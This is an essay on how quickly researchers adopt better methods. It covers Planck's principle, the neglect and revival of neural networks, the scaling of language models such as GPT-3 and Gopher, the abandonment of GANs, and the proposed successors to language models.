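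The study covered one unusually famous theory in one country. It may also overstate how quickly Darwin won, because scientists could accept that species evolve while rejecting natural selection, his explanation of how it happens. But *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) reports that later tests on other scientific revolutions have also given little support to the idea that established scientists are slower to accept them. It suggests that scientists have a lot to lose by ignoring a revolutionary idea once it has emerged. A powerful scientist might have more influence over ordinary research, where it is less obvious which approach is best.

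They tested this by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Using software that groups papers by topic, they identified 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked, and matched them with subfields whose leading scientists were of similar age and eminence but had not died. If a subfield changed after a death and the matched ones did not, the death was probably the cause.

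After a leading scientist died, former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have, while other scientists published about 9% more. Most of that increase came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before and who drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers by non-collaborators among the most cited 1% in their year rose by about 38%, while the number of little-cited papers hardly changed.

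So leading scientists did affect what others worked on, but Planck's explanation, that opponents would not change their minds, doesn't fit the evidence very well. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they did not want to challenge a dominant figure. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited scientists, compared with 4% after the deaths of the others. Most of the effect came from scientists who died relatively young, so it was not due mainly to elderly scientists clinging to the ideas of their youth.

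Deliberate obstruction by the leading scientists also seems unlikely to explain much. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and only three edited journals. Their collaborators may have obstructed newcomers, however. In subfields where more collaborators had held such positions, fewer outsiders arrived after the leading scientist's death, though these subfields also differed in other ways.

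It is unclear how much these scientists delayed progress overall. The newcomers did not publish more papers in total, so their work in the new subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Their papers also added to earlier research more often than they overturned it. Azoulay and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply outside the life sciences, especially where research requires expensive equipment or companies choose the projects. This limits what anyone can infer from the findings about AI, even though many AI researchers once dismissed neural networks.

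### New ideas in crowded fields

A new idea can also be slow to catch on when nobody is defending the old one. Johan Chu and James Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They compared years in which a field published few papers with years in which it published many. In large fields, the most-cited papers received a bigger share of citations and kept their position for longer, even though more papers might be expected to bring more new ideas and faster turnover.

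Chu and Evans suggested that this happens because readers have limited time. When thousands of papers appear each year, researchers and reviewers can't consider each one carefully, so they judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know. This encourages authors to build on famous papers. An unusual idea also has less chance to gain a following gradually, because new papers keep competing for the same readers.

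If they are right, a field could neglect a better approach even if its members are dissatisfied with the current one and no leading scientist scares newcomers away. Adding researchers might make this worse. In the company experiments, researchers could overcome resistance by paying a cutter or sending in consultants, but no single person has as much influence over the attention of a whole field.

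But citations are an imperfect guide to what researchers believe. They may cite a famous paper out of habit while working on something different, and a field that has found the right theory should keep citing it. Large fields may also be older and have fewer basic questions left, although Chu and Evans reduced this problem by following the same fields as they grew. They found that attention becomes more concentrated as a field grows, but did not measure how often the field settles on the wrong idea. A group with its own money can also pursue a neglected idea without first winning the field's attention, as Whittle did once he found bankers to pay for his engine.

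## Neural networks in AI research, 1969 to 2017

Neural networks are a famous case of a neglected method in AI research. They date from the 1950s and are the basis of nearly all of today's leading AI systems. Most of the field lost interest in them in the late 1960s, took them up again in the mid-1980s and dropped them again in the 1990s. They became the standard method only after 2012. Some researchers who kept working on them have blamed the neglect on colleagues being too attached to other methods. If they are right, reluctance to replace methods that seemed good enough may have held back AI for decades.

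### How a network learns

A neural network is a set of simple units, loosely modeled on brain cells. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and sends out a signal that depends on the total. Researchers show the network examples with the correct answers instead of writing rules for the task, and a training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the errors.

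The best-known early network was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. It had one layer of adjustable weights, which severely limited what it could learn. For example, a unit might have two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and fire if their weighted total is more than 1.5. If both weights are 1, it fires only when both inputs are 1. But no choice of weights and threshold will make it fire only when exactly one input is 1, a task called "exclusive or". Each weight would have to exceed the threshold, and the threshold could not be negative, because the unit must not fire when both inputs are 0. The sum of the weights would then also exceed the threshold, so the unit would wrongly fire when both inputs are 1.

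One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It fires only when both inputs are 1, and then it subtracts 2 from the output unit's total. With an output threshold of 0.5, a single input of 1 still makes the output fire, but two inputs of 1 give a total of 0.

Such "hidden" units are hard to train. If units either fire or don't, a slight change to a hidden unit's weight usually leaves the answer unchanged, so it doesn't show how to improve the answer. Backpropagation, the method that eventually solved this problem, uses units whose output changes smoothly. If raising a weight by 0.01 would reduce the error by 0.002, backpropagation raises that weight a little. It works backward from the output to calculate the effect of every weight in one pass. Testing the weights one at a time in a network with 10,000 of them would take 10,000 trials for every round of adjustments.

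### *Perceptrons* and the groups that had already left

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what single-layer networks could and could not do. They proved, for example, that such a network would have to be very large to tell whether a figure was one connected object or several. They also guessed that adding layers would not help much. According to the usual story, their book ended research on neural networks.

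The main American groups had mostly given up before it appeared. For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) interviewed many of the people involved and found that they had known about the limits of single-layer networks since at least 1961. They also knew that hidden units would help, but couldn't train them. Bernard Widrow said his group at Stanford University "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Around 1965 he turned to antennas that could learn to ignore interference, using a training rule he had helped invent for networks. A group at the Stanford Research Institute stopped in about 1966, when its money was running out and each small advance was getting harder.

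These researchers had tried neural networks for years and left because they had stopped making progress, not because they were content with an older method and reluctant to try a new one.

Rosenblatt carried on until he died in a boating accident in 1971. His main backer, the US Office of Naval Research, could typically give a project $40,000 or $50,000, while the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. That agency had chosen to back symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as symbols and rules. Lack of money clearly limited what Rosenblatt could build. But Marshall Yovits, who had handled his navy funding, told Olazaran that a large perceptron would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. Another navy official, Marvin Denicoff, recalled that Rosenblatt had already failed to attract more money well before the book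 came out.

Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* did make it harder to return to neural networks. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) examined how researchers came to believe that the book had shown the whole approach to be hopeless. Its proofs covered only simple networks, and the evidence on more complex ones could be read in different ways. Olazaran argued that the pessimistic reading became the official one because symbolic AI researchers were establishing their approach and needed to justify their claim to the field's money and authority.

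Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admitted that there had been "some hostility in the energy behind the research". He and Minsky had thought networks were wasting money and talent, though he said most of their motivation was more fundamental. He also complained that readers had taken a study of what networks were good for as proof that they were useless. Minsky never changed his mind about networks, and in an interview published by Web of Stories, an online archive of recorded recollections, he called it a "false rumor" that later networks had escaped the limits he and Papert had found.

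Minsky and Papert were rivals of the network researchers and firmly believed that networks were a mistake. Neither their rivalry nor their belief was a form of contentment, but people who took the conclusion of *Perceptrons* on trust may have been glad of a reason not to look further.

### What Minsky could not afford

Minsky had once been an enthusiast. In 1951 he helped build a learning machine with 40 artificial neurons and about 300 vacuum tubes. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) reproduces his explanation of why he stopped. He had hoped that a big enough network might learn to imagine things, but concluded that either the idea was bad or it would take "thousands or millions of neurons", which he couldn't afford to build. At the 1951 machine's ratio of tubes to neurons, a network of a million neurons would have needed more than seven million tubes.

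Paul Werbos, who described a form of backpropagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis, remembers Minsky's reasoning less kindly. In Mind Matters' *How Marvin Minsky Inspired Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), he says Minsky couldn't get networks to work, couldn't find anyone who could, and decided they must be impossible. Even on this account, Minsky gave up on networks because he thought they would fail.

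Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google, had a similar experience as a graduate student in the early 1980s. After hearing a talk by Geoffrey Hinton, a leading advocate of neural networks, Norvig and his friends built one that learned "exclusive or". They gave it a real problem and ran it for a night and another day, but it never settled on an answer, so they went back to symbolic methods. In the interview that Liu quotes, Norvig guesses that a modern computer would have finished in five seconds.

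*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) offers a general explanation for experiences like these. An idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available machines and software, rather than because it is better. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by 1989, including an early form of backpropagation that Hooker dates to 1963. But training a network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and ordinary processors were slow at this because they handled instructions mostly one after another and spent much of their time moving data to and from memory. Graphics chips, developed for video games and animation, could do many simple calculations at once, and researchers began using them for networks in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats.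 A year later another team did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Programming languages also favored the symbolic approach. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to master Lisp or Prolog, which suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write.

Chip makers could have built hardware for neural networks earlier, and Hooker blames their caution partly on the success of general-purpose chips. Because those chips kept getting faster on a predictable schedule, companies could count on steady profits without taking risks. Their caution was sensible, even if it sounds like contentment. If a special chip would be four times as fast as current general-purpose chips but takes three years to develop, and general-purpose chips double in speed every 18 months, they will match the special chip by the time it goes on sale. Hooker puts the typical cost of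 developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million, and there were too few neural network researchers for sales to recover that. Several groups built machines for AI anyway, but most of these favored logic programming, and the promising neural network chips didn't last.

Hardware can speed a method up as well as hold it back. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) notes that deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, benefited once graphics chips suited it.

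When neural networks came back in the mid-1980s, Papert rejected the idea that slow computers had delayed their revival. He wrote that the demonstrations that had excited people ran on small computers, and that researchers could easily have done them in 1970. One network had needed only 2,232 rounds of training to learn "exclusive or".

But learning "exclusive or" had no practical use. A demonstration in 1970 might have persuaded more people to work on networks, and they might have improved the algorithms sooner. They would still have lacked the machines to train a network that could compete with other methods. Papert warned that networks would cope badly with problems of realistic size. He turned out to be wrong, but nobody could have shown this on the computers of 1970, or even 1988.

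### A second retreat

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made backpropagation widely known. Better algorithms and computers soon let researchers train networks with about 10,000 weights and four layers, according to Liu. Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained networks to read handwritten digits. Banks adopted this system, which by the late 1990s was reading more than 10% of all the checks in the United States, according to a 2015 review in *Nature* by LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton.

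Most researchers turned away from neural networks during the 1990s, and many adopted the support vector machine. Given examples from two categories, it finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Its mathematics was well understood, and for given settings its training always reached the best solution. Training a neural network didn't guarantee this, and the result could depend on the initial weights. For images, researchers usually designed features by hand, such as summaries of the edges in each part of a picture, and gave the support vector machine these features instead of the raw image.

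These rivals were good even at recognizing handwritten digits, the task networks were best known for. In 1998, LeCun's team published a comparison of methods on a standard set of 10,000 digits. The best network got 0.7% wrong and the best support vector machine 0.8%. A support vector machine lowered the record error rate to 0.56% in 2002, and a network lowered it to 0.4% the next year, a difference of 16 digits. Someone choosing a method for a different problem would have learned little from results this close.

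The *Nature* review gives the main technical reason for the retreat. Researchers widely thought that a network could not learn useful features without much built-in knowledge, and that training would get stuck on a poor solution. They were wrong, but they could cite many failed attempts.

Other evidence looks more like reluctance. One of Norvig's interviewers recalled that in about 2003 Daphne Koller, a leading machine learning researcher, told him the best handwriting systems were neural networks, but so ad hoc that "we shouldn't focus on" them. In the exchange, which Liu reprints, Norvig agreed that he should have paid more attention. He also thought the criticism had some basis, because researchers had tuned their systems to individual examples in a small collection of digits. They knew the networks worked on digits but doubted they would work on anything else.

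The best-known complaints about rejected papers come from Hinton and LeCun. In a 2019 lecture, Hinton recalled that a leading conference turned down one of his papers in 2007 because it had already accepted another on deep learning. In 2012 LeCun sent an angry letter to the organizer of a computer vision conference that had given his team's paper poor reviews. The paper reported better results than any published method on three standard tests, and he complained that the reviewers had faulted the system for learning all its features from data.

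Both men were describing their own rejections, and major conferences reject most of the papers they receive. But if LeCun described the reviews fairly, his reviewers preferred their usual approach to a method that had outperformed it on their own tests. That is closer to good-enough reluctance than anything Minsky did. The reviews also came in the last months before opinion in the field changed.

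Money for neural network research was scarce, but from 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funded a small program, led by Hinton, that brought together researchers interested in networks. Like the bankers who backed Whittle's jet engine, the institute helped a few believers continue their work while larger organizations pursued other approaches.

### Three quick conversions

If researchers had resisted neural networks mainly because they were attached to their old methods, the resistance should have continued even after networks clearly performed better. Speech recognition, computer vision and translation each provide a test of this, because in all three fields networks replaced a method that specialists had refined for years.

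Speech recognition came first. In 2009 Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton showed at the University of Toronto that a network with several hidden layers could compete with the best systems on a small test of recognizing speech sounds. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft tried a similar network on recorded telephone conversations. It got 18.5% of the words wrong, compared with 27.4% for a well-tuned version of the standard method. By 2012 Google was using a neural network for voice search on Android phones. Adoption therefore took about three years from the Toronto result, or one year from the first large-scale test.

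Speech researchers had tried neural networks before. In a joint 2012 paper, groups from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM explained that networks with one hidden layer had achieved some success about twenty years earlier, but not enough to seriously challenge the standard method. Neither the computers nor the algorithms of the time could train deeper networks on large amounts of speech.

The ImageNet contest was the turning point in computer vision. Programs learned from about 1.2 million labeled photographs, then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. A program made an error if the right category wasn't among its five best guesses. The winners' error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, both with hand-designed features. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won with a neural network that had an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, which still used hand-designed features,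 had an error rate of 26.2%. At the previous year's pace of improvement, the drop from 25.8% to 15.3% would have taken more than four years.

Most entries in 2013 used neural networks, and nearly all did in 2014, so the field changed methods in one to two years. Counting from 2011, when a network from a Swiss laboratory won a contest to recognize German traffic signs, would add only a year. The winning error rate fell to about 11% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015, compared with about 5% for a trained person who attempted the task.

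Translation took slightly longer. In 2014 Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le of Google trained a network to translate whole sentences from English to French. It scored 34.8 on a standard measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. A conventional system, which translated phrase by phrase, scored 33.3, but the best published result was 37.0.

In September 2016, after developing its phrase-based system for about ten years, Google switched Chinese-to-English translation to a neural network. In November it did the same for translation between English and eight other languages. These translations made up more than a third of all requests. Google's researchers reported that the network made about 60% fewer errors on average in several major language pairs, though their test used fairly simple sentences. Google moved more languages over in 2017. The first replacement came two years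 after the 2014 paper, and engineers spent part of that time making the network accurate and fast enough for millions of users.

These lags of one to three years are much shorter than the decades that tractors and oxygen furnaces took to spread. Many researchers who had spent their careers on other methods switched to neural networks themselves, so the field did not have to wait for a new generation, as Planck's principle would suggest it must.

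Switching was also unusually cheap. A vision researcher could buy a suitable graphics card for about $500 and download the winning team's code, while a steelmaker had to build a furnace. Public contests made the advantage hard to dispute, and companies were competing for the same users. The quick conversions therefore show that AI researchers gave up old methods once the evidence was clear and switching was cheap, but they are weaker evidence of what researchers did while the evidence was mixed.

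### Whether anyone could have known before 2009

Before 2009, the case for neural networks was strong only for a few tasks, such as reading handwriting. In speech recognition they had not outperformed other methods, and in general image recognition nobody had shown that they would. A researcher who chose a support vector machine in 2005 was usually choosing the method with better evidence behind it. The argument about reluctance requires that people knew enough about the new method to see that it was promising, and most of the field did not. It also requires that the new method was better, but a network small enough to train in 2005 was often no improvement.

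Earlier researchers also lacked computing power and data. Krizhevsky's 2012 network took five to six days to train on two graphics cards. On equipment a thousand times slower, six days would become more than 16 years. If the computing power a laboratory can afford doubles every two years, it grows a thousandfold in about twenty years, so a similar laboratory in 1992 could not realistically have trained the network. It would also have lacked the training data, since the ImageNet collection first appeared in 2009.

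Even with these explanations, some of the reluctance was probably contentment with existing methods. Reviewers who disliked learned features, and colleagues who knew that networks led in handwriting recognition but saw no reason to study them, were too quick to dismiss a promising idea. Their attitude may have delayed the research that would have shown how good networks were. As with the British Air Ministry and the jet engine, it is hard to separate satisfaction with the present method from honest doubt about the new one.

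Reluctance to use neural networks can account for roughly two or three years of delay at most in computer vision before 2012, when a network won the ImageNet contest. Researchers were training small networks on graphics chips by the middle of the 2000s, but the large image collection they needed arrived only in 2009, and the contest began in 2010. The limit is less clear in speech recognition, because large collections of recorded conversation had existed since the 1990s. Researchers with more interest in networks might have tested deep ones as soon as they had suitable chips, perhaps several years before Microsoft did.

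This estimate takes the arrival of data and suitable chips as given. If networks had been more popular in the 1990s, somebody might have collected a million labeled photographs sooner, or adapted graphics chips as soon as they were powerful enough. Reluctance could then have delayed progress by longer than the estimate implies. But a few laboratories were keen on networks throughout those years, and they did not manage either of these things sooner. Once the data and chips were available, two students and their professor needed only two gaming cards to persuade other researchers.

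## The scaling up of language models, 2018 to 2023

By 2018 neural networks had taken over speech recognition, computer vision and translation, and some researchers seemed ready to stop there. That June, Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, said the field had "pretty much stopped trying to mirror human thinking" and was concentrating on engineering what people had already invented. According to Axios' *AI researchers are halting work on human-like machines*, he did not consider this pessimistic, because he thought improving existing discoveries would bring big advances even without another breakthrough.

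Axios linked the halt in work on human-like machines to a lack of recent progress, and noted that Geoffrey Hinton had said the previous September that researchers needed to start over. On that account, the halt is a weaker example of good-enough reluctance than if the field had given up because its current methods were so profitable. People who can't see a way forward are not turning down a breakthrough within reach. Moore's remark also didn't fit two of the best-known laboratories. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, and OpenAI, a younger one in San Francisco, were both openly trying to build human-level AI. OpenAI published the first of its GPT models in the same month that Moore spoke.

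### A bigger version of the same model

The GPT models are language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. They use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. OpenAI made each GPT larger than the last and changed little else, an approach known as scaling. GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, which are mostly the weights that training adjusts. GPT-3, from May 2020, had 175 billion.

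OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, but it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. For instance, a user could type in some scrambled words with their solutions, and GPT-3 would unscramble the next one. It could also do some arithmetic, translate into English and answer analogy questions.

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had reported that a language model's errors fall along a smooth curve as its developers add computation, data and parameters. GPT-3 stayed on the curve. An early and influential account of these results came from Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who signs his work with his first name. Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), gives the formula as:

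L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of a quadrillion calculations a second for a day. L is the "loss", which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. GPT-3 took 3,640 units, so its loss was about 1.73, equivalent to giving the right token a typical probability of 18%. Every tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about 10%. With a thousand times as much computation as GPT-3, the formula predicts a loss of 1.24, or a probability of about 29%.

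A company could therefore estimate how much a bigger budget would lower a model's loss, but not which abilities the model would gain. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted GPT-3's abilities quantitatively. He had thought that by about 100 billion parameters, the gains might be too small to justify building larger models.

Gwern took the results as support for the scaling hypothesis. Its strong form is that once researchers have a simple design that works at any size, they can get ever more intelligent behavior just by training larger versions on enough varied data. He thought DeepMind believed only a weak form, in which researchers must first invent separate algorithms for abilities such as memory and exploration, and can then scale up each one.

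### A forecast that richer rivals would not follow

GPT-3 was expensive for a research project, but a large company could easily afford it. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* estimates that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, and that trial runs and early experiments brought the total to about $49 million.

Google had two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, with plenty of money, hardware and talent. Gwern argued that they lacked "the courage of their convictions". In his view, Google Brain cared too much about products to spend heavily on scaling up language models. DeepMind was easygoing, because it thought rivals would struggle to match its people and software, and Google's money gave it no reason to bet everything on one approach. OpenAI couldn't compete with DeepMind on those terms, so it had little to lose.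 Gwern thought few organizations would change their research philosophy because of GPT-3. On October 26, 2020, five months after it came out, he noted that no other model of its type had more than 17 billion parameters.

He portrayed DeepMind as an incumbent too content to hurry. But he also thought that neither laboratory believed the strong scaling hypothesis, which points to honest doubt as well.

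In an online discussion that summer, a critic replied that this could matter only in the short term. Companies already knew that bigger models were better, and would keep building them to compete with one another, whatever they believed about intelligence. They would progress one paper at a time and be at most a few years behind. Gwern answered that a few years could decide who got there first, and would be a large part of the remaining time if human-level AI was close. He added that many companies could have used neural networks for vision long before 2012 and hadn't. The reply was that it is hard to be fanatical without results, and that by 2020 AI had plenty of them.

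### How long rivals took to train their own

DeepMind was much closer to a rival model than Gwern knew. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) describe Gopher, a transformer with 280 billion parameters, in *Scaling Language Models*. They collected the web text for training it in November 2020, the month after Gwern's check, and dated the model to December. Rethink Priorities therefore counts only 7 months from GPT-3's publication to a better model. Gopher outperformed earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks where a comparison was possible, though scale helped less with logic and mathematics.

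Rae and colleagues wrote that Gopher's purposes included safety research and understanding how strong language models could contribute to artificial general intelligence. DeepMind had apparently begun work on smaller predecessors before GPT-3 appeared. Geoffrey Irving, a senior member of the Gopher team, later said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" to build a model that large.

DeepMind then improved on OpenAI's recipe, aiming to get the most out of a fixed computing budget. Chinchilla, which it published in March 2022, had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, but DeepMind trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the two models needed about the same amount, but Chinchilla did better on most tests. Rethink Priorities estimates that DeepMind's recipe would cut the computing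 cost of a model like GPT-3 to about a third.

Google Brain's delay is harder to measure. Google announced LaMDA, a language model for conversation, in May 2021, and gave its size as 137 billion parameters in a paper the following January. If LaMDA was already that large when Google announced it, Google was at most 12 months behind GPT-3. Otherwise it could have been up to 20 months behind. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, followed in April 2022, about 22 months after GPT-3. Google built PaLM partly to test a system for training one model on thousands of chips and partly to see what greater scale would do. Google had also been building huge "sparse" models, which use only part of the network for each token. Gwern left these out of his count because they need far less computation than other models of the same size.

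Rethink Priorities concludes that DeepMind and Google already had the computing power, data and engineers, but did not realise how useful large language models would be or how predictably they would improve with size. Most other developers were short of computing power, and some also gained by waiting. Meta's deliberate copy of GPT-3 came out 23 months after the original, in May 2022. Its computing cost about $6 million in total, compared with $49 million for OpenAI's.

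The report also estimates that if OpenAI had kept its results to itself, another developer would have needed about 6 more months to find the scaling curve or build a model as capable as GPT-3, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 months. This is an informed guess, but it suggests that the industry's lack of interest could not have held back large language models for long after 2020.

The delay before GPT-3 may have been longer. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play the board game Go in 2017, used about half as much computation as GPT-3, by OpenAI's estimate. According to the scaling formula, a language model trained with that much computation would have had a loss only about 3% higher than GPT-3's. So a rich laboratory might have built something close to GPT-3 soon after OpenAI published the first GPT in June 2018, up to 23 months early. The delay caused by reluctance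 was probably much shorter, because engineers were still learning how to split such large models among many chips, and nobody could be confident that spending millions of dollars would work. But the idea was already public, because researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published an early study of scaling in 2017.

The critic was therefore closer to the truth about training than Gwern was. Two years after GPT-3, Gwern wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritizing scaling and that several organizations had built their own versions of GPT-3.

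### Models that the public could not use

Google and DeepMind were slower to release their models than to train them. DeepMind waited about 12 months to announce Gopher, and even then Rae and colleagues wrote, "We will not make this model available publicly." Rethink Priorities estimates that DeepMind could have published the Gopher paper 9 months earlier, and OpenAI the GPT-3 paper 4 months earlier. Both companies seem to have held back partly to delay wide access to a powerful model, which is reluctance out of caution rather than contentment.

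Google kept LaMDA from the general public for longer. It let small groups try limited demonstrations from August 2022, but most people could not talk to a version of LaMDA until Google opened its Bard chatbot in March 2023, 22 months after announcing LaMDA. Two of LaMDA's main developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had wanted to release a chatbot sooner. They left Google in 2021 and started their own chatbot company.

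Google worried that a chatbot would give false or offensive answers. In December 2022 its executives told staff that such mistakes would hurt Google more than they would hurt a small startup, because people trust Google's search results. Google also faced a replacement effect, because a chatbot that answered questions directly could reduce the searches that earned it advertising money.

These worries had some basis. In November 2022 Meta withdrew a public demo of Galactica, a language model for science, after three days of complaints that it wrote convincing nonsense. In February 2023 an advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google knew that chatbots were promising and could easily have released one in 2021, but it isn't clear that the company would have been better off. Contentment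 with a very profitable search engine may have made the risks look larger to Google, but there is no way to tell this apart from ordinary caution using the public record.

On November 30, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, an improved version of GPT-3 that people could chat with on a simple web page. More than a million people signed up within five days. Google announced Bard in February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on March 21, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. In April it announced that it was merging Google Brain with DeepMind.

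Gwern predicted in 2022 that the tech giants would be "too terrified of PR" to give the public direct access to their models, and that startups would produce the striking applications. He was right about the giants for about ten months. He later called the prediction his most important wrong one, and wrote that ChatGPT had been a "Sputnik moment" that frightened the giants into removing all their guardrails. He exaggerated, because Google opened Bard through a waiting list and limited the length of conversations. But Google changed course once a rival's success had made holding back more dangerous than going ahead, and the speed of the change suggests that it had been able to release a chatbot for some time.

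Google released a chatbot to the public 22 months after announcing LaMDA in May 2021, but the public waited only 18 months because ChatGPT came out first. LaMDA may not have been as good in May 2021 as ChatGPT was at its release. Still, an earlier chatbot might have brought in money for the next model and started the rush to build larger ones sooner. The rush also pulled researchers away from other work. According to Gwern, DeepMind's merger with Google Brain ended its research on Gato, a single model for many kinds of task, because Google wanted a competitor to ChatGPT.

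### Did image researchers abandon a method that worked?

Researchers can also neglect a method because they have moved on to a newer one. Ian Goodfellow invented generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in 2014. A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real photographs. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to make more realistic images.

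GANs were the leading way to generate images until about 2020, and one called BigGAN amazed researchers in late 2018. Developers then turned to other methods, especially diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in many small steps. By 2022 they were training these on billions of images, and hardly anyone was trying to train GANs on that many.

The usual explanation is that GANs are unstable. Each of a GAN's two networks has a task that keeps changing as the other improves, so training can suddenly collapse. Gwern, in *GANs Didn’t Fail, They Were Abandoned* (2022), argued that the evidence for this came from old, small models. BigGAN's lead developer had trained a version on 300 million images, about 300 times the usual number, without a collapse. Gwern belonged to a volunteer group that in 2020 trained GANs on about 110 million images. Their training was also stable,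 although a software error spoiled the quality of the images. Gwern asked other researchers for examples of large GANs that had failed and received none. BigGAN's lead developer said he had simply become interested in something else.

In Le Random's *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, Goodfellow recalls friends objecting from the start that training one network was hard enough without training a second inside the process. He says this difficulty is largely why GANs are no longer the best method, since later ideas avoided the extra complexity.

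In March 2023, Kang, Zhu and colleagues published a large-scale test, *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis*. They made StyleGAN2, a popular GAN, almost six times larger, and its images got worse. Its score on a standard measure of how far generated images differ from real ones rose from 29.9 to 34.1 (lower is better). They then redesigned it, for example by letting the text of a request determine which image filters the generator used. The final model, GigaGAN, had a billion parameters and trained stably.

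GigaGAN scored 9.1 on the same kind of measure, compared with 9.6 for Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, and 10.4 for OpenAI's DALL·E 2. It took about a quarter less computing time to train than Stable Diffusion and made an image in 0.13 seconds instead of 2.9. But the best diffusion model in the comparison scored about 7. Kang and colleagues also admitted that GigaGAN's images did not look as good as DALL·E 2's, despite its better score.

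This supports Gwern's claim that GANs could be made much larger, but not his suggestion that greater scale would solve their problems. He could reply that StyleGAN2 was a poor starting point, since he had already found that it handled varied images poorly, and that nobody had tried scaling up BigGAN in the same way. "Abandoned" is also too strong, since the survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) lists numerous recent GANs that make images from text.

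If image researchers gave up on GANs too early, they did so by moving from an established method to a newer one, diffusion models, so contentment was not the reason. Most researchers followed the approach that was improving fastest, and few went back to check the one they had left. GigaGAN arrived about four and a half years after BigGAN. Diffusion models were producing better-looking pictures in the meantime, so users mainly missed out on faster image generation.

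## AI laboratories and possible successors to language models, 2024 to 2026

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, build their main products on large language models. In May 2026 Scott Alexander argued in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that these labs "won't risk pursuing" a different approach while this one keeps producing good results. He thinks a new approach becomes useful when making the old one bigger no longer brings much improvement, and that language models haven't reached that point.

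If they do reach it, Alexander expects "a few months of confusion" while the labs try proposals they already have. Once one of them worked, progress would resume from where it had stopped. He thinks the change would be quick because the labs already have the computing power. Developers spent most of the five years between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and they wouldn't have to do so again.

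Alexander describes something close to good-enough reluctance, though he thinks it would cause little delay. He was answering people who believe that human-level AI needs a new approach and is therefore far away. Nobody can test his prediction of a few months yet, because language models are still improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But there is already evidence on whether labs ignore alternatives and whether those alternatives are better.

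### What the critics are building

Yann LeCun, who helped develop neural networks for reading checks, is the best-known critic of language models. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers them a dead end and left Meta to build "world models". These learn to predict what will happen in the physical world, including the results of an action. In LeCun's design, a network receives part of a video and predicts an abstract summary of the missing part. Because it doesn't predict every pixel, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

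Meta funded this research for years. In June 2025 its researchers announced V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video. After training on another 62 hours of robot recordings, it could control robot arms to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. LeCun left Meta late that year, and his new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In May 2026 researchers close to him published theoretical support for the training method but also found that current models were still brittle.

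Ilya Sutskever, who helped start the rush into neural networks in 2012 and later became OpenAI's chief scientist, has raised even more. In a November 2025 interview he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He expected larger models to keep improving but not to transform the field again, because in his view they generalize from their training much less well than people do. He thought the field was returning to an age of research.

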